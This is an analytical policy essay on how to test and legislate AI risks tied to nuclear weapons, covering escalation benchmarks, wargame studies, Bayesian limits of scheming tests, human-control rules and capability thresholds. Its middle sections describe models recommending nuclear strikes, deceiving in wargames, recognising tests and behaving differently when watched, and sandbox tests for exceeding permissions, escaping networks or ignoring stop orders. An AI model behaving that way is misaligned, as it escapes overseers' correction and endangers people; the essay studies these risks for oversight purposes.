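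Rare choices are hard to find by testing. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 1 per cent of its answers to some prompt, five runs will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

The acting country affected the rate of nuclear threats and use more than the added sentences did. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The sentences about survival and a nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 8 percentage points at most. Differences between countries may be reasonable. For example, Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether a difference comes from bias in the model or accurately reflects the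 country's doctrine.

Behaviour in one area was also a poor predictor of behaviour in another. Gemini recommended against arms-control cooperation in 69 per cent of its responses, though it often showed restraint in crises. The format may partly explain this, because it allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

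Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using its results to rank models for nuclear work. The warning is sensible, and the eight models tested are also older than systems such as GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is more useful as a test method than as a ranking. An agency that wants to install a model could repeat each prompt many times, vary the wording and the country, and see which changes alter the advice.

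### Crisis simulations

Unlike a single multiple-choice question, a simulation lets a crisis develop over many turns. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early example in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one of the five models tested played all eight countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times and found sudden, unpredictable escalation. GPT-4-Base, the only model without training on human feedback, escalated most.

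Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that a user could reduce escalation fairly easily. They repeated part of the earlier experiment with a small model from Mistral. Adding fewer than 50 words telling the model to think through ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. It also eliminated nuclear actions, of which there had been about six across ten games. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model and ten games per condition are too little evidence to support that conclusion for nuclear advice, but the experiment does show that testing a model without such adjustments can overstate the danger of a carefully configured one.

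In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

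All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, which the game then escalated at random to simulate accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 much safer than it was.

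In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result from a game similar to Payne's. Two AI players in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may cause escalation, while others blame training text full of Cold War strategy. They acknowledge that a few runs of each version cannot settle the matter. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either the objectives or the way players chose moves could explain the different results.

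The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same decision in a fictional conflict and varied only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine took part.

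### Whether a scenario predicts behaviour in use

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a model has a fixed tendency to escalate that a test could measure and a user could rely on. A model may treat a game as fiction and play to win. League and Dawson also point out that wargames push players towards action in a way that real life does not. In actual use, a model would have different instructions, documents and tools, and would usually advise people who can reject its advice. A high rate of nuclear use in a game therefore doesn't measure the chance of a strike in a real crisis.

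Results in real use could also be worse than in the games, because real crises have deadlines and governments have objectives, and both were associated with more nuclear use in the games. Written scenarios are best used to find out what changes a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues argue that evaluators should then test the complete system, with its own instructions, data and tools, and study how people work with it.

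A trial with officers would come closer to measuring the risk. Evaluators could give half the officers an ordinary briefing and the other half an AI-assisted one, and plant a false warning in the data. With about 60 officers in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second accepted the false warning. The trial could also include scenarios in which the attack is real but a tired analyst might miss it, to measure the AI's benefits as well as its harm.

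### Tests for scheming and loss of control

Unlike the methods described so far, tests for scheming do not assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Evaluators typically give a model a goal that conflicts with its operators' instructions, along with an apparent chance to pursue it in secret. They compare its behavior when someone seems to be watching and when no one does. They may also look for suspicious gaps in its abilities, and examine its written reasoning or internal activity for signs that it is hiding something.

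In tests for loss of control, evaluators put an agent in a sealed copy of a computer network and give it a task that would be easier if it exceeded its permissions. For a nuclear facility, the test environment might be a simulated plant where the agent must diagnose a fault without changing any settings. The evaluators record whether it tries to change them, whether it looks for a way out of the network, and whether it stops when told to.

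Deception in a wargame is weaker evidence that a model would deceive the people it works for. In Payne's simulation, Gemini's actions matched its announced intentions only half the time, and Claude often went further than it had announced once the stakes were high. Bluffing an opponent was a legitimate move in that game, so the results show only that the models can deceive.

A bad result in a realistic test is strong evidence of a problem, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that there is none, because a model that detects a test can behave well until it is over. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested.

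Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model schemes, and a test exposes 90 per cent of scheming models. After a clean result, the chance that the model schemes falls to about 1 per cent. Now suppose that a scheming model recognizes the test nine times in ten and behaves perfectly when it does. The test then exposes only 9 per cent of scheming models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent. Repeating the test would help little if the model recognized it every time for the same reason.

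Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by running the system on live data alongside the existing staff, who don't see its output. Over a year, a warning centre could learn a lot about false alarms this way, but it would almost certainly see no real attack. To find out whether the system would detect one, testers would still need a simulation, which the model might recognize as a test.

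### Rules on human control

US policy requires human control over nuclear use. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In December 2024 Congress stated in a defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out such decisions. Guidance issued alongside NSM-25 had turned this principle into a prohibition for agencies, but President Trump rescinded both the guidance and the memorandum in June 2026.

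Other countries have made similar promises. China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such statements, all except Israel and North Korea.

It is hard to specify what human control requires. An officer with two minutes to approve an AI system's assessment is in the loop but has little control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes this point about leaders who depend on AI assessments or must decide too quickly to question them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For example, a rule could require that at least one source of warning reach the president without passing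 through the same AI system, and that crews regularly practise with the system switched off.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 5 June that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, would introduce the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act the following Monday. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also direct the Pentagon to have human oversight and a manual override for AI-enabled systems "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold".

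The prohibition is worth having, but few people propose to let AI make that decision, and a president could still make it on the basis of a bad AI assessment. The reliability threshold is more worrying. Testers would need about 300,000 realistic events without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that a warning system errs less than once in 100,000 events. No one has data on real nuclear attacks, so many of those events would have to be simulated. It would be safer to keep the override permanently for anything connected to nuclear weapons.

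The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that account for AI. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but AI may undermine both assumptions. Periodic review suits AI because a developer can update a model, or a commander can put it to a new use, long after the original test. Much of the result would have to stay secret, but a government could at least publish the date of each review and confirm that it covered AI.

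### One programme or several

There is some case for testing government uses of AI and commercial models in the same programme, because the same model may fall into both categories, tests for scheming are similar wherever a model is used, and few experts have the necessary clearances. The ATOMIC Act's definition of an incident, which includes loss of control of weapons and facilities, also seems to support a broad programme.

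But NNSA would be a poor overseer of nuclear command, which the military runs, or of commercial reactors, which the NRC regulates. It would also sometimes review its own choices, since it is bringing AI into warhead modelling and simulation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A programme built around developers would tend to test models on their own, but the failures described here often depend on a particular crew, data feed or deadline.

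Separate programs that share their results would work better. NNSA and CAISI could test a commercial model once and pass their findings to any agency that wants to install it. The Defense Department would then test each complete system with the people who will use it, under outside review, and repeat the test after any important change to the model, its instructions or its data. The NRC could require the same of plant operators, with lighter duties for tools that can't affect safety or security. A rule based on where AI is used would also cover small specialized systems.

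The main risk of dividing testing among agencies is that each will assume another has done it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a named official to approve each AI system used in nuclear command, and by giving plant operators the same duty for systems that affect safety or security. These officials and operators should also have to report failures to NNSA and the developer, since the same model may be in use elsewhere.

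## Naming dangerous capabilities before they appear

Whichever agency does the testing, Congress would have to define which nuclear weapons abilities count as dangerous before anyone has publicly shown a model that has them. Weapons scientists could describe these abilities best, but they are not allowed to discuss much of what they know. A precise public definition could also help someone trying to design a weapon. For example, a statute covering any model that could solve a particular design problem to a stated accuracy would reveal which problem the laboratories consider hard and how accurate a solution has to be.

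Drafters who use only public sources can still face this difficulty. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student, designed his bomb using only public sources, but the government classified the design and, according to Zhang and Henderson, made it illegal to distribute.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Drafters don't know which task will matter, how well a model must do it, or which mix of general skills will let a model do it. Different research would reduce each of these uncertainties, so it helps to treat them separately.

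Even experts can be wrong about which tasks to worry about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by a method the United States had given up decades earlier as inefficient. Foreign governments had mostly been watching for newer methods. An AI system might similarly help most with something specialists have stopped worrying about, or with something nontechnical, such as deceiving a supplier. Weapons scientists and intelligence analysts can narrow the possibilities because they know where past programmes got stuck.

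How accurate a model must be to be dangerous depends partly on who is using it. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and an uncorrected mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete the project about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for a model that is right 99 per cent of the time. But if the user catches and corrects half of the mistakes, the weaker model's success rate rises to about 36 per cent. Because no single score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous in every user's hands, the best evidence would come from trials that measure uplift for particular kinds of people.

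The mix of skills is probably the hardest to predict. Developers train general models on physics, programming and planning for ordinary reasons, and a dangerous ability might appear only when a model is good enough at several of these together. It could also appear with little notice. Ortega points out that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then rated o1, released in December 2024, a medium risk. The rating covers all four kinds of weapon at once, so the change is not evidence that nuclear capability in particular rose. NNSA would need to compare many models' scores on open tests with their scores on classified ones to learn about nuclear weapons specifically.

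### The dispute over the nuclear classifier

The best-known disagreement about this concerns the classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA to recognize worrying nuclear conversations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre (Gault, 2025, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, WIRED).

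She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier protects nothing. She considers it unsubstantiated to assume that nuclear capability will emerge without further training. Anthropic replies that developers should build safeguards ahead of the risk. Its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains the underlying concern that, because the physics behind reactors is also useful for weapons, a model that gets better at one may get better at the other.

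The main question is whether a model can work out information that was not in its training data. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a weapon without secret documents, so keeping secrets out of the training data does not guarantee that a model lacks the capability. But laboratory staff gave the physicists feedback on their ideas, and a model without such feedback might produce a design that looks right but is wrong. Khlaaf's claim about training data still seems too strong, but she is right about the evidence, since neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published a result showing that nuclear capability has emerged in this way.

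Zhang and Henderson quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic said it had warned about a year earlier that models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years, and that those risks were now substantially closer. By 2025 Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out serious uplift for biological weapons. The forecast was therefore reasonable for biology, but nobody outside the classified programme can say whether it was right about nuclear weapons.

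NNSA could find out more with questions whose answers the government has never released. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guessed would average 25 correct answers and would score at least 40 less than once in 1,000 attempts. A score of 40 would therefore suggest that the model had worked out some of the answers or learned them from a leak, and either would be concerning. If several generations of models stayed near 25 while their physics and engineering scores rose sharply, that would support Khlaaf's view, provided the testers had tried hard enough to bring out what the models knew.

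A developer could also train two versions of a model, one with nuclear texts and one without, and compare them on the same questions. A small difference would suggest that general skills matter more than specialized reading. The experiment would take the least compute with small models, but they may lack the general skills that would make up for the missing texts.

Even if Khlaaf is right that a model will not acquire the capability without further training, someone who downloads or steals the weights can provide that training. A legal definition should therefore cover both the model as the developer trained it and the versions an attacker could make from it at modest cost.

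Anthropic has the better case on the classifier. An unnecessary voluntary safeguard wastes some engineers' time and occasionally flags a harmless conversation, whereas one that arrives late may be useless. This argument does not extend to a law that bans models, because a mistaken ban does much more harm. Nuclear materials and facilities also have physical barriers and mature security frameworks that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, biosecurity and cybersecurity lack.

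### Fixed lists and general standards

A fixed list of tasks gives developers the clearest rule. Congress might cover any model that can, for example, diagnose a fault in enrichment equipment about as well as an experienced engineer. But anyone who reads the list learns what the government considers useful to a weapons programme. The list also omits whatever its drafters failed to foresee, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the listed tasks without changing much else.

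A general standard covers tasks that nobody has thought of. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 defines AI security risk partly as the potential to "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a nuclear or other weapon. The phrase reveals no secrets and will not go out of date, but it does not specify how much help is substantial, so a developer and an official could honestly disagree about the same test result.

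Courts often make vague standards more precise by applying them to many cases. Drivers know roughly what "reasonable care" means because judges and juries have considered thousands of accidents. Nuclear cases will probably be rare, and much of the evidence in them will be secret, so "substantially facilitate" might still be vague decades later.

Adding the model's benefits to the standard makes it harder to apply. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft, defines acceptable levels of risk mitigation by reference to a frontier model's anticipated benefits. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits, and a nuclear incident would cause $1 trillion in damage. The benefits exceed the expected damage only if the model adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of an incident. No existing test can distinguish an added risk of 0.5 points from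 one of 2 points, so the official would have to guess.

General standards work better where mistakes have minor consequences. The phrase "substantially facilitate" is probably good enough for deciding which risks companies may share information about, but it is a poor basis for a criminal charge.

### Warning signs with a margin

A warning sign is an ability that is not dangerous in itself but should appear before the dangerous one. Testers can measure some of these abilities without secret information, such as skill at planning long engineering projects. AI developers already use something similar called capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which new protections become necessary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists these thresholds as one of the common elements.

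The warning level has to be low enough that a model doesn't pass from "no warning" to "dangerous" before anyone can respond. A simple formula is:

W = D − (g × t + s + u)

Here D is the score at which experts think the danger begins, and W is the warning level. The best models' score rises by g points a month, and t is the time between tests plus the time needed to respond, in months. The term s allows for sampling error, and u allows for ability that the testers failed to bring out.

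Suppose D is 80 out of 100 and scores rise by 2 points a month. Tests take place every three months, and a response takes another three. Sampling error is about 7 points for a test of 200 questions, and the testers allow 6 points for hidden ability:

W = 80 − (2 × 6 + 7 + 6) = 55

The margin needs to grow when progress speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If nuclear-related scores also rose twice as fast, g would be 4 and the warning level would fall from 55 to 43. A lower level flags more harmless models, which adds testing work. If 40 of 200 models score at least 55 and 80 score at least 43, and each full test takes 12 person-weeks, the work would double from 480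 to 960 person-weeks.

D is the least reliable number in the formula. Experts might reasonably put it anywhere from 70 to 90, and nobody can check their guess until a model reaches that level. A cautious agency would use 70, which lowers the first warning level from 55 to 45. The warning sign also might not appear first, because a model could become useful to a weapons programme through a skill the test doesn't measure.

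### The precursor traits in the superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI that surpasses people in general, rather than nuclear capabilities specifically. It would penalize warning signs of superintelligence as heavily as superintelligence itself. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill names six "precursor" traits that its drafters think could be steps toward superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them.

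The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already do both. If so, the bill would outlaw systems that people use every day. Reason opposes the bill, but this criticism relies on the sponsors' own description of existing models.

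The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the proposal would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. If the sponsors want to stop the most capable systems now, the traits roughly suit that aim. But the traits no longer provide advance warning, because the leading systems already meet them.

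The main definition has a similar problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify whether "human performance" means that of an average person or the best expert. If it means an average person, some current models might qualify. Individuals who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason reports that the penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

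Elsewhere, the summary describes a milder response, in which the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. That would be sensible after a warning sign, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on possessing the system in the first place. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without defining.

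A nuclear law that copied this structure might ban any model with expert knowledge of reactor physics, on the grounds that it "could lead to" help with a weapon. Fusion companies and university departments would be among the first to violate the ban.

The Office of Sen. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* states that the senators' 2024 proposal, which included nuclear threats, was limited to the most advanced models that were "still yet to be developed". This would exempt products already on the market. But people often find better ways to use a model after its release, so an exempt model could become dangerous. It would be better to cover existing models too and make testing the first response to a warning sign.

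### Classified annexes and broad mandates

Congress could also publish a short general rule and put the details in a classified annex. NNSA could then name exact tasks and scores, and update them when intelligence agencies learn what a foreign programme is struggling with.

Because the annex would be secret, most developers could not know whether their models were covered, and it could be badly out of date without anyone outside the government noticing. The Federation of American Scientists article on the cyber benchmark objects to accepting important AI decisions purely on institutional faith, and a secret definition would require a lot of it. The annex should therefore determine only which models NNSA examines, never who has broken the law. Cleared auditors from outside NNSA could check the annex every year, and the agency could publish the date of the last revision without revealing what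 changed.

One possible compromise is to give all developers a list of warning signs similar to the risk indicators that NNSA shared with Anthropic. The list would be less precise than the annex, but would give developers some idea of what to look for.

The last method is to test widely and report to Congress before regulating anything. The stated purpose of S. 2938, a bill still before Congress, is to supply empirical data so that regulatory decisions are based on testing. The ATOMIC Act takes the same approach to nuclear risks, although testers can still infer roughly what to look for from its definition of an incident. Rep. Jacobs's office says she wants to guard against new risks "before they become real-world threats".

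This method best suits what is currently known, because a vague definition does little harm if it only triggers a test. It also gives testers time to develop their methods and train certified assessors, which the Institute for Security and Technology expects to take several years.

But a report alone does not stop developers from building a dangerous capability. If testers found a serious capability in March, the annual report reached Congress in December, and Congress took another 18 months to pass a law, other developers would have had more than two years to reach the same capability. A broad mandate should therefore include a faster route for alarming results, such as a duty to tell the Secretary of Energy, the developer and the relevant congressional committees within a few days.

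### A hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no author or issuing organization, would replace a single trigger with a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The Commerce Department's standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and safeguards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies would check whether each model's safeguards match its level.

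The proposal takes as one of its models the Energy Department's system for sorting its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories. An accident at a Category 1 facility could seriously affect people beyond the site, while one at a Category 3 facility would have significant effects only nearby. Officials start by comparing the amount of each radioactive material present with a published threshold. If a building has half the threshold amount of one material and 60 per cent of the threshold for another, they add the fractions to get 1.1 and treat the building as over the threshold.

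AI capabilities do not add up like this. A model that is halfway to a dangerous level in physics and 60 per cent of the way there in planning might be harmless, or it might have just the combination of skills a weapons programme needs. A scale does not remove this uncertainty about the mix of skills.

The proposal also cites biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory precautions for work with microbes. Other useful comparisons are the US select agent list, which names pathogens and toxins that laboratories may handle only under special rules, and nuclear export lists, which name goods that need a licence.

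| System | What officials check | How the hazard can change |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department hazard categories | Amount and form of radioactive material | Someone brings in or removes material |
| Select agent list | Identity of the organism or toxin | Someone modifies the organism, or it evolves |
| Nuclear export lists | Type and technical specifications of the goods | A buyer finds a substitute or a new use |
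| Proposed AI hazard scale | What a model can do in tests | A user adds tools, documents, computing power or training |

Two teams that test the same AI model can get very different results depending on how hard they try, whereas two inspectors who weigh plutonium or identify a bacterium will usually get the same answer. A user can also change the model's capabilities without its developer knowing. Once a company has published the weights, assigning the model a higher hazard level will not recover the copies.

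The older systems still offer some practical lessons. The Energy Department bases its categories on what could happen if the protections failed, so an AI scale should grade the model without its safeguards. The agencies that keep the select agent list must review it at least every two years, although an AI list would need more frequent reviews. Export officials also learned not to rely on a list alone. After inspectors discovered Iraq's nuclear programme, supplier countries added a second list in 1992, for industrial goods that also have nuclear uses. US rules also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are for a nuclear weapon.

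For nuclear risks, the plan to test the levels against real incidents would make little progress, because there is no public case of an AI model helping someone obtain a nuclear weapon. Six months is also very little time to develop the tests, which nobody has agreed on yet. The agencies could meet the deadline by publishing provisional levels, but should not attach heavy penalties to them. They should also give each model a separate level for each kind of risk, because a single level could not show that a model is, for example, extremely good at hacking but no more helpful with weapons than a textbook.

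Embedded examiners may be the most useful part of the proposal. They could see a model's abilities change during training and ask for a test of its nuclear-relevant capabilities before the developer sets a release date. At least some of them would need security clearances to understand what NNSA found.

### A worked example

A nuclear capability trigger could combine several of these methods. This draft uses the numbers from the earlier calculation:

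- Before releasing a general-purpose model or one for engineering, its developer runs an unclassified test of 200 problems. The model has to diagnose faults and plan repairs on unfamiliar but harmless industrial equipment. The developer removes the model's refusals and gives it the tools that users will have.
- NNSA's provisional estimate is that the danger begins at a score of 80. The warning level is 55, which leaves a margin of 25 points.
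- A model that scores 55 or more goes to NNSA for a full classified test. The score has no other legal consequence.
- After 12 months, NNSA reviews the test and both levels. The trigger stays in force until the review is complete, so that officials cannot end it by missing the deadline.

The test measures general engineering because the ability to replace missing experts may be one of the most important things a state like Libya could get from a model. The test also discloses nothing about weapons, and a small company could run it without a clearance.

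Now suppose a manufacturer of industrial pumps trains a model to help maintenance crews in food factories. The model contains almost no information about nuclear physics, but it scores 71, which is above the warning level, so NNSA has to test it. The full test finds nothing alarming. The mistake takes up about 12 person-weeks of scarce experts' time and delays the manufacturer by perhaps a month. A rule that banned every model above the warning level would have blocked a useful product.

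The trigger would also miss some dangerous models. For example, a company might sell an agent that negotiates with suppliers by phone and email. The agent might score 38 because it is bad at engineering, yet be excellent at inventing plausible businesses and keeping a false story consistent for months. A group that already has a few capable engineers could use it to deceive the staff of a facility that holds nuclear material. In that case, the drafters would have guessed wrong about which task would matter. They could add a test of deception, but many harmless sales and customer service models would then reach the warning level too.

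The annual review should therefore cover more than the two numbers. NNSA could give the full test to a few models that scored below 55, chosen for unusual strengths, and record every model's open and classified results. After 30 or 40 models, it could begin to see whether the open score predicts the classified results. If models that score 70 on the open test are no more help with a weapon than models that score 40, NNSA should replace that test instead of adjusting the warning level.
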